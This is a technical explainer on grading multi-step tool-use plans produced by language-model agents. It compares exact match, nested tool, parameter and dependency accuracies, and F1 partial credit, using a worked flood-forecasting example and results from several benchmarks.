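# Scoring multi-step tool-use plans: exact match, partial credit and the limits of tool selection accuracy

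## What a tool-use plan contains and how it can be graded

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, completes tasks by calling other software. To answer one request, the model might query a database, pass the results to a simulation and send the simulation's output to a mapping program. To measure this ability, researchers often ask the model for a plan and score it. The plan lists the software the model would use, in order, and the data each piece would receive. The choice of score matters because a plan that names all the right software can still fail when someone runs it, and plans other than the expected one can work.

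### Tool calls

A tool is a piece of software that a model can request by name, such as a calculator, a search engine or a flood simulator. Each request, or tool call, contains the tool's name and a value for each input (also called a parameter or argument) the tool needs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model writes the request in a fixed format, separate code performs the operation, and the model reads the result. The model receives the tool's description and output, but not its code.

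That description usually follows a standard format. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a technical standard for connecting models to outside software, requires each tool to have a unique name and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their data types. An output schema, which does the same for the result, is optional. One example is a weather tool whose only required input is a location, given as a city name or zip code. A call with the location "New York" returns a short text that gives the temperature (72°F) and conditions (partly cloudy). A second weather tool has an output schema and returns temperature, conditions and humidity as separate named fields, so a later call can use the temperature alone.

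A simple schema check will reject a call if the model supplies a number where the tool needs text, but it will accept "Newark" when the user asked about New York, since both are text.

### Plans, bindings and dependencies

Many requests need several calls, and the later calls need what the earlier ones produced. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *m&m's*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for plans that mix text, images and audio, give the case of a user with a picture of an unfamiliar garment. An image classifier labels it "kimono", and a Wikipedia search then takes that label as its search term. They define a plan as a sequence of tool calls,

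P = [t_1(a = v, …), t_2(a = v, …), …, t_m(a = v, …)]

where t_1 to t_m are the tools in order, each a is the name of an argument and each v is its value. The value may be the output of an earlier tool. Spelled out a little more fully, a plan is an ordered list of steps, each of which names a tool, its inputs and outputs, and the earlier steps it draws on.

Giving each input its value is called parameter binding. The value can come from the user's request, as the picture does here, or from an earlier step's output, as the search term does. An earlier step's output does not exist yet when the model writes the plan, so the plan needs a notation for referring to it. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which calls use the outputs of earlier calls, gives every call a label, so that a later call can take `$var_1.result$` as an input. One of its problems is to find the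 radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The plan has four calls, which compute the area of the square, divide by 2, divide by pi and take the square root. Only the first call contains the number 3.4. Each of the others contains a reference to the result of the call before it. When the calls run, these references are replaced by numbers, and the last call returns 1.3564 feet.

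A dependency is a link between a step and an earlier step whose output it uses. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) draws *NESTFUL*'s plans as graphs, with an arrow from one call to another wherever the first call's output fills an argument of the second. The poster problem is a simple chain. Other plans fork or merge, for instance when a third call needs the results of two earlier ones. A step has to wait for every step that has an arrow pointing to it, while two steps with no path between them can run in either order or at the same time.

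Formats differ in whether the model has to state the dependencies between steps. The format used by Basu and colleagues has no field for them, so a reader has to work them out from the references among the inputs. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 233 planning tasks over 26 disaster-response tools, requires the model to state them. Each step has six fields: a step number counting from 0, the tool (called an agent), the inputs, the outputs, the number of the earlier step it depends on, and the names of the outputs it takes from that step. A value of -1 in the dependency field means that the step depends on no earlier step. The inputs and the dependency fields record the same link, so an error by the model can make them disagree.

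### Plans written in full and calls chosen one at a time

A model can write the whole plan before any tool runs, or it can choose one call, wait for the result and then choose the next. Anthropic's documentation describes the second pattern as a loop in which the model requests a call and the developer's code runs it and returns the output, until the model stops requesting tools. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both patterns, which it calls holistic and step-wise planning. In a holistic task, the model receives the request and the available tools and must produce the complete chain of calls in one pass. In a step-wise task, it also receives the calls made so far and their results, and must supply the next one to three actions.

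When a model writes a full plan in advance, binding means writing a pointer to a value that does not exist yet, whereas in the loop the model copies a value that has already been returned. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's shopping cart example, one call creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to put into every later call that adds an item. The protocol treats the identifier as ordinary text, so it does not link the calls itself. A model that plans ahead can point to the wrong step, and a model in the loop can copy the wrong string, but the model in the loop sees any error message before it makes the next call.

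Some methods mix the two approaches. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the model writes a plan and normally follows it, writing a new one only when a new observation or a recoverable failure gives it reason to. Other methods only resemble the loop. Chen and colleagues include a version of ReAct, a prompting method in which the model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation. In their version, no tool runs. The model fills in each observation with a guess about what the step would produce, then outputs a complete plan.

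### Three ways to grade

To grade a plan, researchers usually need to compare it with a reference plan, the plan that a benchmark's creators count as correct for a given request. Chen and colleagues wrote their reference plans before the requests. They took a valid chain of tools, had the language model GPT-4o write a request that named no tools and that a disaster manager might make, and had experts review each pair of plan and request twice.

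Exact match, the strictest grading method, gives a plan a score of 1 if every graded field of every step agrees with the reference plan and 0 otherwise. Partial credit rewards the parts that are right. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), for example, gives half a point for tool selection when a required tool is missing or a clearly irrelevant one is present. In an execution check, the grader runs the calls and inspects the answer or the resulting state of the system. This requires working tools, which many benchmarks lack, but the plan does not have to resemble the reference. Basu and colleagues apply all three methods to the same predictions.

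### A flood forecast and four faulty versions of it

Suppose a city official writes: "The file `rain_tuesday` has the latest rain radar, and `rain_monday` has yesterday's. How deep will the flooding be in the next few hours?" The request names files and a goal but no tools, as in Chen and colleagues' tasks. The reference plan R, a simplified form of a chain in *DisasterBench*, has three steps.

| Step | Tool | Inputs | Output | Dependency |
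|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rainfall forecast | `rain_tuesday`, from the user | Rainfall forecast | None |
| 1 | Format conversion | Rainfall forecast, from step 0 | Converted rainfall | Step 0 |
| 2 | Flood depth prediction | Converted rainfall, from step 1 | Water depths | Step 1 |

The middle step is needed because the tools on either side of it come from different research groups and handle different data. Chen and colleagues base the first tool on *DiffCast* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which takes recent radar images and predicts the next ones as a series of frames, each a grid of radar echo values. The flood tool comes from *Pluvial Flood Emulation with Hydraulics-informed Message Passing* (Kazadi, Doss-Gollin and Silva, 2024). That model divides a region into ground cells, takes the rainfall on each cell at each time step, and returns the water depth there. It also needs the elevation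 of the ground, which is left out of R to keep it small. The middle step has to convert radar echoes on an image grid into rainfall on ground cells.

Each of the four faulty plans makes one kind of change to R.

| Plan | What differs from R |
|---|---|
| B | Step 2 takes the unconverted forecast from step 0, and its dependency is step 0 |
| C | Step 0 takes `rain_monday` |
| D | Step 2 has the right input but declares no dependency |
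| E | A fourth step, step 3, estimates traffic speed from the water depths |

B, C and D name the same three tools as R, in the same order.

If someone runs B, the forecast and the conversion both succeed, but nothing uses the converted data, and the flood model receives raw radar frames. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs, and a server that does so properly would return an error, leaving the official with no flood depths. A loose check might let the frames through, because both kinds of data are grids of numbers that change over time. That would be worse, because the flood model would treat echo values as rainfall and return meaningless depths in a map that looks much like any other. Since the model of Kazadi and colleagues feeds each time step's depths into its next prediction, the error would also carry forward. Chen and colleagues' list of permitted links rules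 B out without running it, because the forecast may feed the converter, but only the converter's output may feed the flood model.

C runs without an error. Every tool receives the right kind of data in the right format, and the predicted depths are reasonable, but they are for the wrong storm. No schema could catch this, because `rain_monday` and `rain_tuesday` are both valid files. The mistake can be found only by comparing the plan with the official's request.

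Whether D works depends on the software that runs it. A program that executes steps in order will produce the same water depths as R, since the last step's input still points to the converted rainfall. A program that relies on the declared dependencies may start every step marked as independent at once. It would launch steps 0 and 2 together, and step 2 would fail because step 1 had not yet produced the data it needs. *ParaAgent*, where agents run calls in parallel, has a rule that calls in the same batch cannot satisfy one another's dependencies. A program that ignored the declared dependencies and read the links from the inputs instead would also run D correctly. *NESTFUL*'s format cannot express D because it has no dependency field. It is therefore unclear whether D is a broken plan or a working plan with a clerical error.

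Plan E gives the official the correct depths at step 2, then computes traffic speeds that nobody requested. The extra tool is a real one in *DisasterBench* and takes water depths as input, so the plan runs without error and wastes only one call. In their prompt for writing a plan directly, Chen and colleagues tell models to choose the minimum set of tools, so E violates an instruction even though it answers the question. An extra step would matter more if it changed something outside the computer. Anthropic's documentation lists sending an email and updating a record among the things that tools can do, and a fourth step that emailed a road-closure notice to every driver in the city could do harm.

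## Exact match: when two plans count as the same

Exact match gives a plan full marks or none. Write the predicted plan as P' = (s'_1, …, s'_n) and the reference plan as P = (s_1, …, s_m), where each s is one step. The definition that Chen and colleagues use is then

EM(P', P) = 1 if n = m and s'_t = s_t for every step t, and 0 otherwise.

Two steps are equal only if all six of their fields agree. A model's benchmark score is the share of its plans that get a 1. The best result on DisasterBench's 233 tasks is 73.39%, or 171 perfect plans. The other 62 plans score 0, whether they are wrong in one field or in all of them.

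### The comparison as an algorithm

A program can compute the score like this:

1. Parse the model's text into a list of steps. If that fails, return 0.
2. Count the steps in both plans. If the numbers differ, return 0.
3. Pair the steps by position, first with first, second with second.
4. In each pair, compare the fields one at a time. At the first difference, return 0.
5. If no difference turns up, return 1.

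The four faulty flood plans all score 0, but the program stops at a different place in each. E fails the length check because it has four steps and R has three. C fails at the first input, which names Monday's radar file. B fails at the third step, where the flood model takes its rainfall from step 0 instead of step 1. D fails at the dependency fields of its final step, the only place it differs from R.

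The order of the checks does not affect the score, because any mismatch gives a 0. It matters only for finding where a plan went wrong, which Chen and colleagues do with a separate scan that checks length last.

### When two values are equal

The formula doesn't define what counts as equal for a particular field, so whoever applies it must decide. Chen and colleagues sort the list of dependencies before comparing it, treat -1 and a list containing only -1 as the same, and count two null (empty) values as equal. Without the last rule, R could fail to match itself, because a plan's first step takes nothing from earlier steps and so has a null field, and in some computer languages, such as SQL, comparing two nulls does not return true.

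Other lists are harder to compare. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) labelled many tool calls as right or wrong so they could train a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. In one case, a model searches for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and the reference has the same keywords in reverse order. They accept the call because they ignore order when comparing simple lists. That is sensible for keywords, but if a tool takes latitude and longitude as a single list, the same rule would accept a call that swapped them.

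Numbers and dates can be equal even when they are written differently. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study that traces where the values in tool calls come from, counts two values as matching if they agree after a single change: ignoring letter case and extra spaces, or reading both as dates, numbers or true/false values. For example, 10 matches 10.0 when both are read as numbers. A numeric tolerance is looser and accepts any number within a set distance of the reference. This would suit the poster problem, where one program might return 1.3564 feet and another 1.36, but it would be a bad rule for account numbers.

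A model can also leave out an optional argument and still make the right call. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a request for a list of top players, with a limit of 50. The reference call also sets the page to 0, while the model's call omits the page. The two calls do the same thing because the tool's description gives 0 as the default, but a checker can match them only if it reads that default from the description.

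Free text is the hardest case. "15 June" and "15th June" are the same day. Agarwal and colleagues also treat a birth date written as a timestamp as the same with or without a final Z, which marks universal time. That is probably harmless for a birthday, but a program that read the version without the Z as local time could get a meeting time wrong by hours. If simple clean-up doesn't make two longer phrases match, they use a small language model to measure how similar the phrases are, and accept a score of at least 0.85. This rule catches paraphrases, but it might also accept "north conference room" for "south conference room".

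This kind of leniency can't apply to references to earlier steps, because "step 0" and "step 1" are almost the same text but point to different data. In *ToolLIFT*, You, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a planning model with a reward that gives credit for overlapping words in a value copied from the request, but requires an exact match for a reference to an earlier output. Plan B would get no credit for its wrong reference under either approach.

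Chen and colleagues count text that does not parse as wrong and do not repair it. In their main tests, they also do not use the software settings that force a model to write valid JSON, the structured text format their plans use, because they say such help could inflate the scores. Counting unparseable text as wrong hardly mattered, since format errors made up at most 0.2% of the failures under any planning method. Forcing valid JSON had a larger effect when they tried it on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had been reasoning step by step before writing its plan. Its exact match rose from 36.05% to 62.23%, and wrong parameters were no longer its most common error. A strict score therefore depends partly on how a researcher asks for the plan.

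### How the Berkeley leaderboard matches a call

A benchmark can accept several values for each argument instead of only one. Much of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a widely used public ranking of models by their skill at calling tools, works this way. The software first parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which stores the function's name, the argument names and the values separately. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this removes differences in formatting and argument order, but that the checker still requires the right data types. The checker then looks up each value in a list of permitted ones. People wrote these lists by hand, for example to allow several date formats, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

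Let A_i be the set of permitted values for argument i, and v_i the value the model supplies. The call matches if the function and argument names are right and v_i is in A_i for every i. Ordinary exact match is the special case where each set has one member.

The sets can allow many correct answers. One of the leaderboard's tasks asks for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, which takes three separate calls. Agarwal and colleagues point out that "IL" is as good as "Illinois" and "CHI" as good as "Chicago", and that the calls can come in any order. If the sets allow two names for each state and two for Chicago, there are 4 ways to write the first call and 2 ways to write each of the others. With 6 possible orders, that makes 96 correct answers. The scoring is still all or nothing. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) notes that when a task needs several calls, one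 wrong call fails the whole answer.

*Notation Matters* (2026) reports that version 4, in use in 2026, keeps the tree matcher. This version also adds tests of web search and memory. The leaderboard does not grade everything by matching. In version 3, 1,000 of the 4,951 test cases were conversations with several turns, and *LoopTool* (2025) reports that the software grades these by comparing the state of a simulated system at the end of each turn.

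A list of permitted values contains only what its writers thought of. To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues graded one set of GPT-5.3-chat's answers twice, with the leaderboard's checker and with their own more lenient one. On the leaderboard's single-turn tasks, accuracy rose from 84.13% to 86.73%. Of the 2,351 answers, the lenient checker accepted 67 that the leaderboard's had rejected, and rejected 6 that the leaderboard's had accepted. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 tasks from another source, accuracy rose from 17.35% to 82.32%.

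Part of the gap in the second result comes from faults in the leaderboard's checker rather than from the strictness of exact matching. The checker does not recognise one common data type and abandons any task that uses it. It also requires every correct value to be inside a list of alternatives, so when an argument is itself a list of lists, it treats the inner lists as alternatives. In one case it rejected an argument identical to the reference. The checker does well on the tasks it was built for, and the small gap there is a better measure of the effect of its strictness.

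Some researchers use a language model to make the comparison instead. *UniACE* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to apply version 4's rules, with exact function names and arguments that are "Strict but Smart". What counts as equal then depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a language model as a judge but stopped because it often passed calls with slightly wrong values.

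### Exact match for graphs

Pairing steps by position assumes that a plan has only one right order. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, drop that assumption by treating a plan as a graph, with tools as nodes and an arrow wherever one tool depends on another. If N' and E' are the predicted sets of tools and arrows, and N and E are the reference sets, then

DAG exact match = 1 if N' = N and E' = E, and 0 otherwise.

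DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never lead back to where they started.

Suppose an official has a hazy photo of an evacuation site and wants to know how many people and what vehicles it shows. The reference plan restores the photo, counts the people and then detects the objects, and both of the later steps use the restored photo. A plan that restores the photo, detects the objects and then counts the people is equally good. A list comparison gives it 0, because its second tool differs from the reference plan's. The graph comparison gives it 1, because both plans contain the same three tools and the same two arrows.

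The flood plan R is a chain with only one workable order, so the two comparisons give the same result when its steps are reordered. Chen and colleagues defend their fixed order by arguing that later steps use the outputs of particular earlier ones, and they are right about chains. But 32 of their 233 tasks branch, with one step feeding several others. Their instructions let each step use the output of at most one earlier step, so two steps that share a source never depend on each other. Every branching plan therefore has at least two workable orders, and a model scores 0 if it picks a workable order that differs from the reference.

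Sets lose information too. Wei et al. define the nodes as tools, so two calls to the same tool become one node. For example, a plan that calls a tool for describing maps in words twice, once for a map of forest damage and once for a map of urban damage, has the same tools and arrows as a plan that describes both maps in a single call. You et al. avoid this by comparing multisets, which ignore order but count repeats. The graph in Wei et al. also contains no input values from the request, so plan C, with the wrong storm, counts as a perfect match.

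### One name, several measures

Papers use "exact match" for all of these comparisons and for weaker ones. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 1,200 tools, defines it as a check of whether the predicted tools match the reference tools exactly in "names, not parameters". A separate measure, Tool Usage, covers the parameters. The Amazon report describes the Berkeley leaderboard's matching as exact match even though it permits several values. The choice of definition affects the score, as the faulty flood plans show.

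| Plan | Every field, in order | Tools and links as sets | Tool names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong reference) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (wrong file) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (missing dependency) | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| E (extra step) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D's score in the middle column depends on where the researcher gets the arrows. The declared dependencies give 0 and the inputs give 1.

Claude-4 has an exact match of 0.819 on the sequential tasks of He and colleagues. That score measures how often the tool names were right, while the 73.39% from DisasterBench measures how often everything in the plan was right. The higher score therefore does not show that Claude-4 is the better planner or that its tasks were easier.

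### Why one wrong field fails the plan

The main argument for strictness is that an error in one step can carry through to later ones. Chen and colleagues note that a single wrong reference can route later tools to different data, and their longest task has nine steps. In C, a mistake in the first input makes every later output wrong, even though the remaining steps are correct.

A small difference in the text of a call can also have large consequences. Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks to buy 150 shares. A call with 1500 instead would spend ten times as much money, and one with "Sell" would do the opposite of what the user wanted, yet both look almost identical to the correct call. The same researchers tried grading calls by textual similarity and rejected it, partly because calls that did the wrong thing could still score high.

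These are good reasons to be strict about references, amounts and the choice between buying and selling, but not to fail a model for writing "15th June". Exact match will fail it for that too, unless someone has written a rule to accept that format. Sometimes no rule would help because the reference answer itself is faulty. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational tasks, they corrected the reference answer in 71. In 85 tasks, some of them among those 71, the user had given a date without a year, as in "fly on the 25th of December", but the reference answer included a specific year that the model had no way to determine.

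Both plans that would fail and plans that would work can therefore score 0. Ma and colleagues partly separate the two by scoring the same plans under strict and looser argument matching, but a plan that reaches the right result with different tools would score 0 under both.

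## Tool, parameter and dependency accuracy, and which implies which

An exact match of 0 doesn't show what went wrong. All four faulty flood plans score 0, although B has a wrong link, C has the wrong file, D is missing a dependency and E has an extra step. To tell such errors apart, Chen and colleagues also give every plan in DisasterBench three component accuracies. Each is a yes-or-no score for the whole plan, based on only some of its fields.

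### The four scores

The six fields of a step form three pairs: the step number and the tool, the inputs and the outputs, and the two dependency fields.

If the predicted plan and the reference plan have different lengths, all four scores are 0. If the lengths agree, the rules are:

- Tool accuracy, A, is 1 if every step has the right step number and the right tool.
- Parameter accuracy, Param, is 1 if A = 1 and every step has the right inputs and outputs.
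- Dependency accuracy, Dep, is 1 if A = 1 and every step has the right dependency and the right output names from the earlier step.
- Exact match, EM, is 1 if Param = 1 and Dep = 1.

In every other case the score is 0. Chen and colleagues call the first three "partial-credit" metrics, but no plan gets a fractional score. A nine-step plan with one wrong tool has a tool accuracy of 0, the same as a plan with nine wrong tools.

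Tool accuracy also requires more than choosing the right tools. Plan E calls the three right tools in the right order but gets 0 because it has an extra fourth step. For the hazy photo, the workable plan that detects objects before counting people also gets 0. A model that numbered its steps from 1 instead of 0 would get 0 even if every tool were right.

### The implications

One score implies another if every plan that gets a 1 on the first also gets a 1 on the second. Param and Dep each imply A, because both require A = 1. EM requires both Param and Dep, so it implies all three. Conversely, a plan that passes both Param and Dep has the right length and all six fields right at every step, which is what EM requires.

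Neither Param nor Dep implies the other. Plan C names the wrong radar file but links its steps correctly, so Param is 0 and Dep is 1. Plan D has the right inputs but leaves out a dependency, so Param is 1 and Dep is 0.

The four scores therefore form a diamond:

```
              exact match
             /           \
     parameter            dependency
      accuracy             accuracy
             \           /
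             tool accuracy
```

If a plan gets a 1 on any score in the diamond, it also gets a 1 on every score below that one that is connected to it by a line, so a 0 on any score means a 0 on every connected score above it.

A, Param and Dep are yes-or-no scores, so they could combine in eight ways. Param and Dep can be 1 only when A is 1, which rules out three of these and leaves five possible outcomes for a plan. EM adds no more because Param and Dep determine it.

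| A | Param | Dep | EM | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong tool, step number or length | E |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right tools, both other checks fail | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only the inputs or outputs are wrong | C |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only the dependency fields are wrong | D |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Everything matches | R |

High tool accuracy does not imply high scores on the stricter metrics. Chen and colleagues include a baseline program that receives the correct list of tools and fills in the parameters at random. It scores 100% on tool accuracy and 0% on exact match.

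### From single plans to averages

Let a, p, d and e be the averages of A, Param, Dep and EM over the same set of tasks. Every plan that passes exact match also passes the parameter and dependency checks, so e can't be larger than p or d.

There is a lower limit too. Adding p and d counts the plans that pass both checks twice, so the share that passes at least one of them is p + d − e. All of those plans have the right tools, so this share can't be larger than a. Rearranging p + d − e ≤ a gives e ≥ p + d − a, and therefore

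p + d − a ≤ e ≤ the smaller of p and d.

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is simply 0.

Suppose a model scores 80% on tool accuracy, 72% on parameter accuracy and 76% on dependency accuracy. Out of 100 plans, 80 have the right tools. Of those 80, 8 fail the parameter check and 4 fail the dependency check. If the 4 are all among the 8, 72 plans pass everything. If no plan fails both checks, 12 plans fail and 68 pass everything. Exact match is therefore between 68% and 72%. If the two kinds of failure were independent among the 80 plans, exact match would be 80% × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%, which is near the bottom of the range.

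When a paper reports all four averages, a reader can work out how many plans had each of the five outcomes. Suppose exact match in the example is 71%.

| Outcome | Formula | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or length wrong, like E | 100% − a | 20% |
| Both other checks fail, like B | a − p − d + e | 3% |
| Only inputs or outputs wrong, like C | d − e | 5% |
| Only dependency fields wrong, like D | p − e | 1% |
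| Perfect | e | 71% |

The main table of these scores in DisasterBench gives only A and EM for each model, so p and d could lie anywhere between them. The model with the best exact match, 73.39%, has a tool accuracy of 82.40%, so 9% of its plans had the right tools but some other mistake. We can't tell from the two averages alone how many of these plans resemble B, C or D.

Parameter accuracy includes the tool check, so a model can score low on it without being bad at parameters. A model with 50% on both A and Param got every parameter right in the plans where it chose the right tools. Dividing p by a gives the share of plans with the right tools that also have the right parameters. In the example, this is 72 of 80, or 90%.

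### Why a wrong link usually fails both checks

The parameter and dependency scores check different fields that partly hold the same information, though Chen and colleagues describe the scores as covering "disjoint plan dimensions". When an input comes from an earlier step, the model has to write a placeholder in the inputs field with that step's number and the name of the output. The dependency field repeats the number, and the last field repeats both the number and the name.

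In the flood plan R, the final step's reference to step 1 therefore appears in three places. Plan B refers to step 0 in all three, so a single mistake about where the data comes from makes it fail both checks. Plan D fails only one check because its dependency field omits a link that appears in its inputs.

Suppose that a model never contradicts itself in this way, and that the reference plans don't either. If all the inputs in a plan are right, then the references inside them are right, and so are the dependency fields that repeat them. For such a model Param implies Dep, and the diamond collapses into a chain:

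EM = Param ≤ Dep ≤ A.

Plans like D disappear, and exact match sits at the very top of its possible range.

Parameter accuracy and exact match are logically different, but on DisasterBench they are almost equal. A plan like D has no errors before its dependency fields, so the benchmark's search for the first error in each plan would have to record a dependency error. Based on the published percentages, this happened in roughly 70 of the 16,310 plans that 14 models produced with five planning methods. Over all of those plans, parameter accuracy can therefore exceed exact match by only about 0.4 percentage points.

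For someone who already has A and EM, dependency accuracy would add more than parameter accuracy, because it separates plans like C from plans like B. If a plan fails the parameter check but passes the dependency check, its declared links are right and the mistake is probably in a value from the user's request. If it fails both, the most likely cause is a wrong link.

A benchmark could also remove the overlap if its parameter check compared only the values that come from the user and its dependency check covered all references. C would then fail only the parameter check and B only the dependency check. But B and D would get identical scores, even though D can produce the right water depths and B can't.

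### A chain of scores for a single call

Other benchmarks build the nesting into a product. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, tested how well models use tools when someone has misspelled, scrambled or swapped the names of the tools and their parameters. They score the first call a model makes in three stages:

- Tool selection is 1 if the tool is right.
- Parameter identification is the tool selection score times 1 if the model fills in the right set of parameters, and times 0 if it doesn't.
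- Content filling is the parameter identification score times 1 for each right value and times 0 for each wrong one.

A 0 at any stage makes every later score 0, so scores can only stay level or fall from one stage to the next. A plan with only one call has no dependencies to check, so the implications between scores form a chain instead of a diamond.

On the 105 requests with clean names, GPT-4 chose the right tool 84 times (80.00%), also had the right parameters 55 times (52.38%), and got the whole call right 42 times (40.00%). People averaged 88.57% for choosing the right tool, the same for also identifying its parameters, and 74.29% for the whole call.

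Nested scores can all fall because of errors at the first step alone. In the setting that combined noise in the tool names with noise in the parameter names, GPT-4's scores dropped to 58.10% for tools, 39.05% for parameters and 30.48% for values. The whole decline came from choosing the wrong tool more often, not from filling in values less accurately. Among the calls with the right tool, the share with the right parameters was 67%, compared with 65% before. Among those, the share with the right values was 78%, compared with 76%. The calls with the right tool may have been the easier ones, in which case these ratios overstate the model's ability.

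The same division changes how two models compare. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran later models on the benchmark in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, and the three scores stayed in the same order for every model.

| Model | Tool selection | Parameter identification | Content filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.76% | 49.43% | 31.52% |
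| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.05% | 42.38% | 27.52% |

GPT-4o led Gemini by almost 30 percentage points on choosing the right tool, but by only 4 on getting the whole call right. When the models chose the right tool, Gemini completed the call correctly 56% of the time and GPT-4o 40%.

### When the order breaks

A stricter-sounding score is guaranteed to be lower than a looser one only if both cover the same plans, both count a plan as correct only when every step is correct, and the stricter score includes every condition of the looser one. Many published scores don't meet all three conditions.

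Some graders score later stages on fewer calls. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that had to pick one tool from a list of 5 to 3,000. Its grader checks whether the tool is on the list, then whether the call has the right fields, then whether the user's request supports the values. It stops at the first failure, and each later score covers only the calls that reached that stage. If 40 of 100 calls name a listed tool and 36 of those have the right fields, the reported scores are 40% and 90%, although only 36% of all the calls passed both stages.

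*PluginEval* (2026) describes a similar procedure for tasks with several calls. A language model judges the arguments only for tools that appear in both the prediction and the reference, and skips a tool if either one gives no arguments for it. A prediction that contains only one of five required tools therefore has no argument errors if that tool's arguments are right.

The rule for combining step scores matters just as much. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports a strict score, which is 0 if any call is wrong, and a flexible score, which is the share of calls that are right. The strict score can never be higher than the flexible score on the same predictions. But a plan's parameter score could be higher than its tool score if the tool score is strict and the parameter score is flexible. A three-step plan with one wrong tool and two perfect calls would get 0 for its tools and 2/3 for its parameters.

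Unequal lengths can have the same effect. *RS-Claw* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images, uses four step-level scores with the same names as those in *Earth-Agent* (2025), a benchmark for similar tasks. One, Tool-Any-Order, is the share of reference tools that appear anywhere in the prediction. Another, Tool-Exact-Match, is the share of positions where the predicted and reference lists agree, up to the length of the shorter list. Suppose a model answers the flood request with only the rainfall forecast. Read literally, these definitions give it 1/3 for tools in any order and 100% for exact tool match. DisasterBench prevents this by giving lists of unequal length a score of 0.

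One score may also not imply another, even when the two look nested. The first of the three checks that Garimella and colleagues apply tests whether a tool is on the list, not whether it is the right one, so a call can pass all three and still disagree with the reference answer. When models had one attempt, their average pass rate was 0.438, below their average F1 of 0.511 against the reference answers. When they had up to 15 attempts, knowing only that the previous one had failed, the pass rate rose to 0.586, above the F1, which rose to 0.540.

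F1 combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of reference items that the model found, so a partly correct plan can earn partial credit. The items counted can differ between scores. In *TaskBench* (2023), an early benchmark for multi-step tool use, the tool score counts tools, while the parameter-name score counts pairs of a tool and one parameter name. A tool with two parameters counts once in the first score and twice in the second.

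A model can have a higher F1 for parameter names than for tools. For example, a task might need one tool with two parameters, and the model might call it correctly but add an unnecessary tool with one parameter. It has found the only tool it needed, but only half of its tools are right, so its tool F1 is 0.67. It has also found both of the parameter names it needed, and two of its three are right, so its parameter-name F1 is 0.80. This kind of counting lets vicuna-13b score 83.63 on parameter names and 80.59 on tools in the single-tool tasks of *TaskBench*. GPT-4 scores 97.02 on parameter names and 96.91 on tools in a set of everyday tasks.

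The reversal is larger and more common in m&m's. Llama-3-70B has a tool-F1 of 78.73 and an argument-name F1 of 84.97, and eight of the nine models in the same table score higher on argument names than on tools. Ma and colleagues describe joining a tool and all its argument names into a single string, then comparing the sets of strings. Under that description, argument-name F1 can exceed tool-F1 if a plan uses one tool in several ways. Suppose the reference and predicted plans both call a weather tool once with a city and once with a city and a date, but the reference then calls an email tool and the prediction calls a text-message tool. One of the two tools in each plan matches, compared with two of the three strings.

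That should be rare in m&m's, where no reference plan has more than three steps. If each tool in a plan always comes with the same argument names, a matching string requires a matching tool and the sets are the same size, so the argument score can't be higher than the tool score. A gap of six points suggests that the scoring program counts each argument name separately, as in *TaskBench*, or averages the two scores differently.

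Mixtral-8x7B, writing full plans in the same setting, has a higher F1 for argument names (72.52) than for tools (66.79). When Ma and colleagues grade whole plans as right or wrong, the scores follow the expected order. The model gets every tool right in 45.80% of plans, every tool and argument name right in 45.12%, and every argument value right as well in 9.75%.

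## Giving credit for the parts of a plan that are right

Exact match gives a nearly perfect plan the same score as an empty reply. To separate the two, researchers count the parts of a plan that match the reference plan and report the count as a fraction.

### Precision, recall and F1

The most common scores treat each plan as a collection of items, which can be tools, links between steps, or arguments. Let X' be the items in the predicted plan, X the items in the reference plan, and |X' ∩ X| the number that appear in both. Then

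precision = |X' ∩ X| / |X'|

recall = |X' ∩ X| / |X|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|X' ∩ X| / (|X'| + |X|).

Precision falls when a model adds wrong items, and recall falls when it leaves out correct ones. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low, so a model can't score well by naming everything. A model that answered the flood request with all 26 of DisasterBench's tools would have a recall of 1, a precision of 3/26 and an F1 of 0.21.

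Plan E has the three right tools and one extra, so its tool-F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.86. Plan B has the right tools, but one of its two links starts at the rainfall forecast instead of the format conversion, so it shares one link with R and its link-F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5.

For arguments, an item can be a tool with a parameter name or, more strictly, a tool with a parameter name and its value. Plan C has every parameter name right, but one of its three values, `rain_monday`, is wrong, so it scores 1 on names and 0.67 on values.

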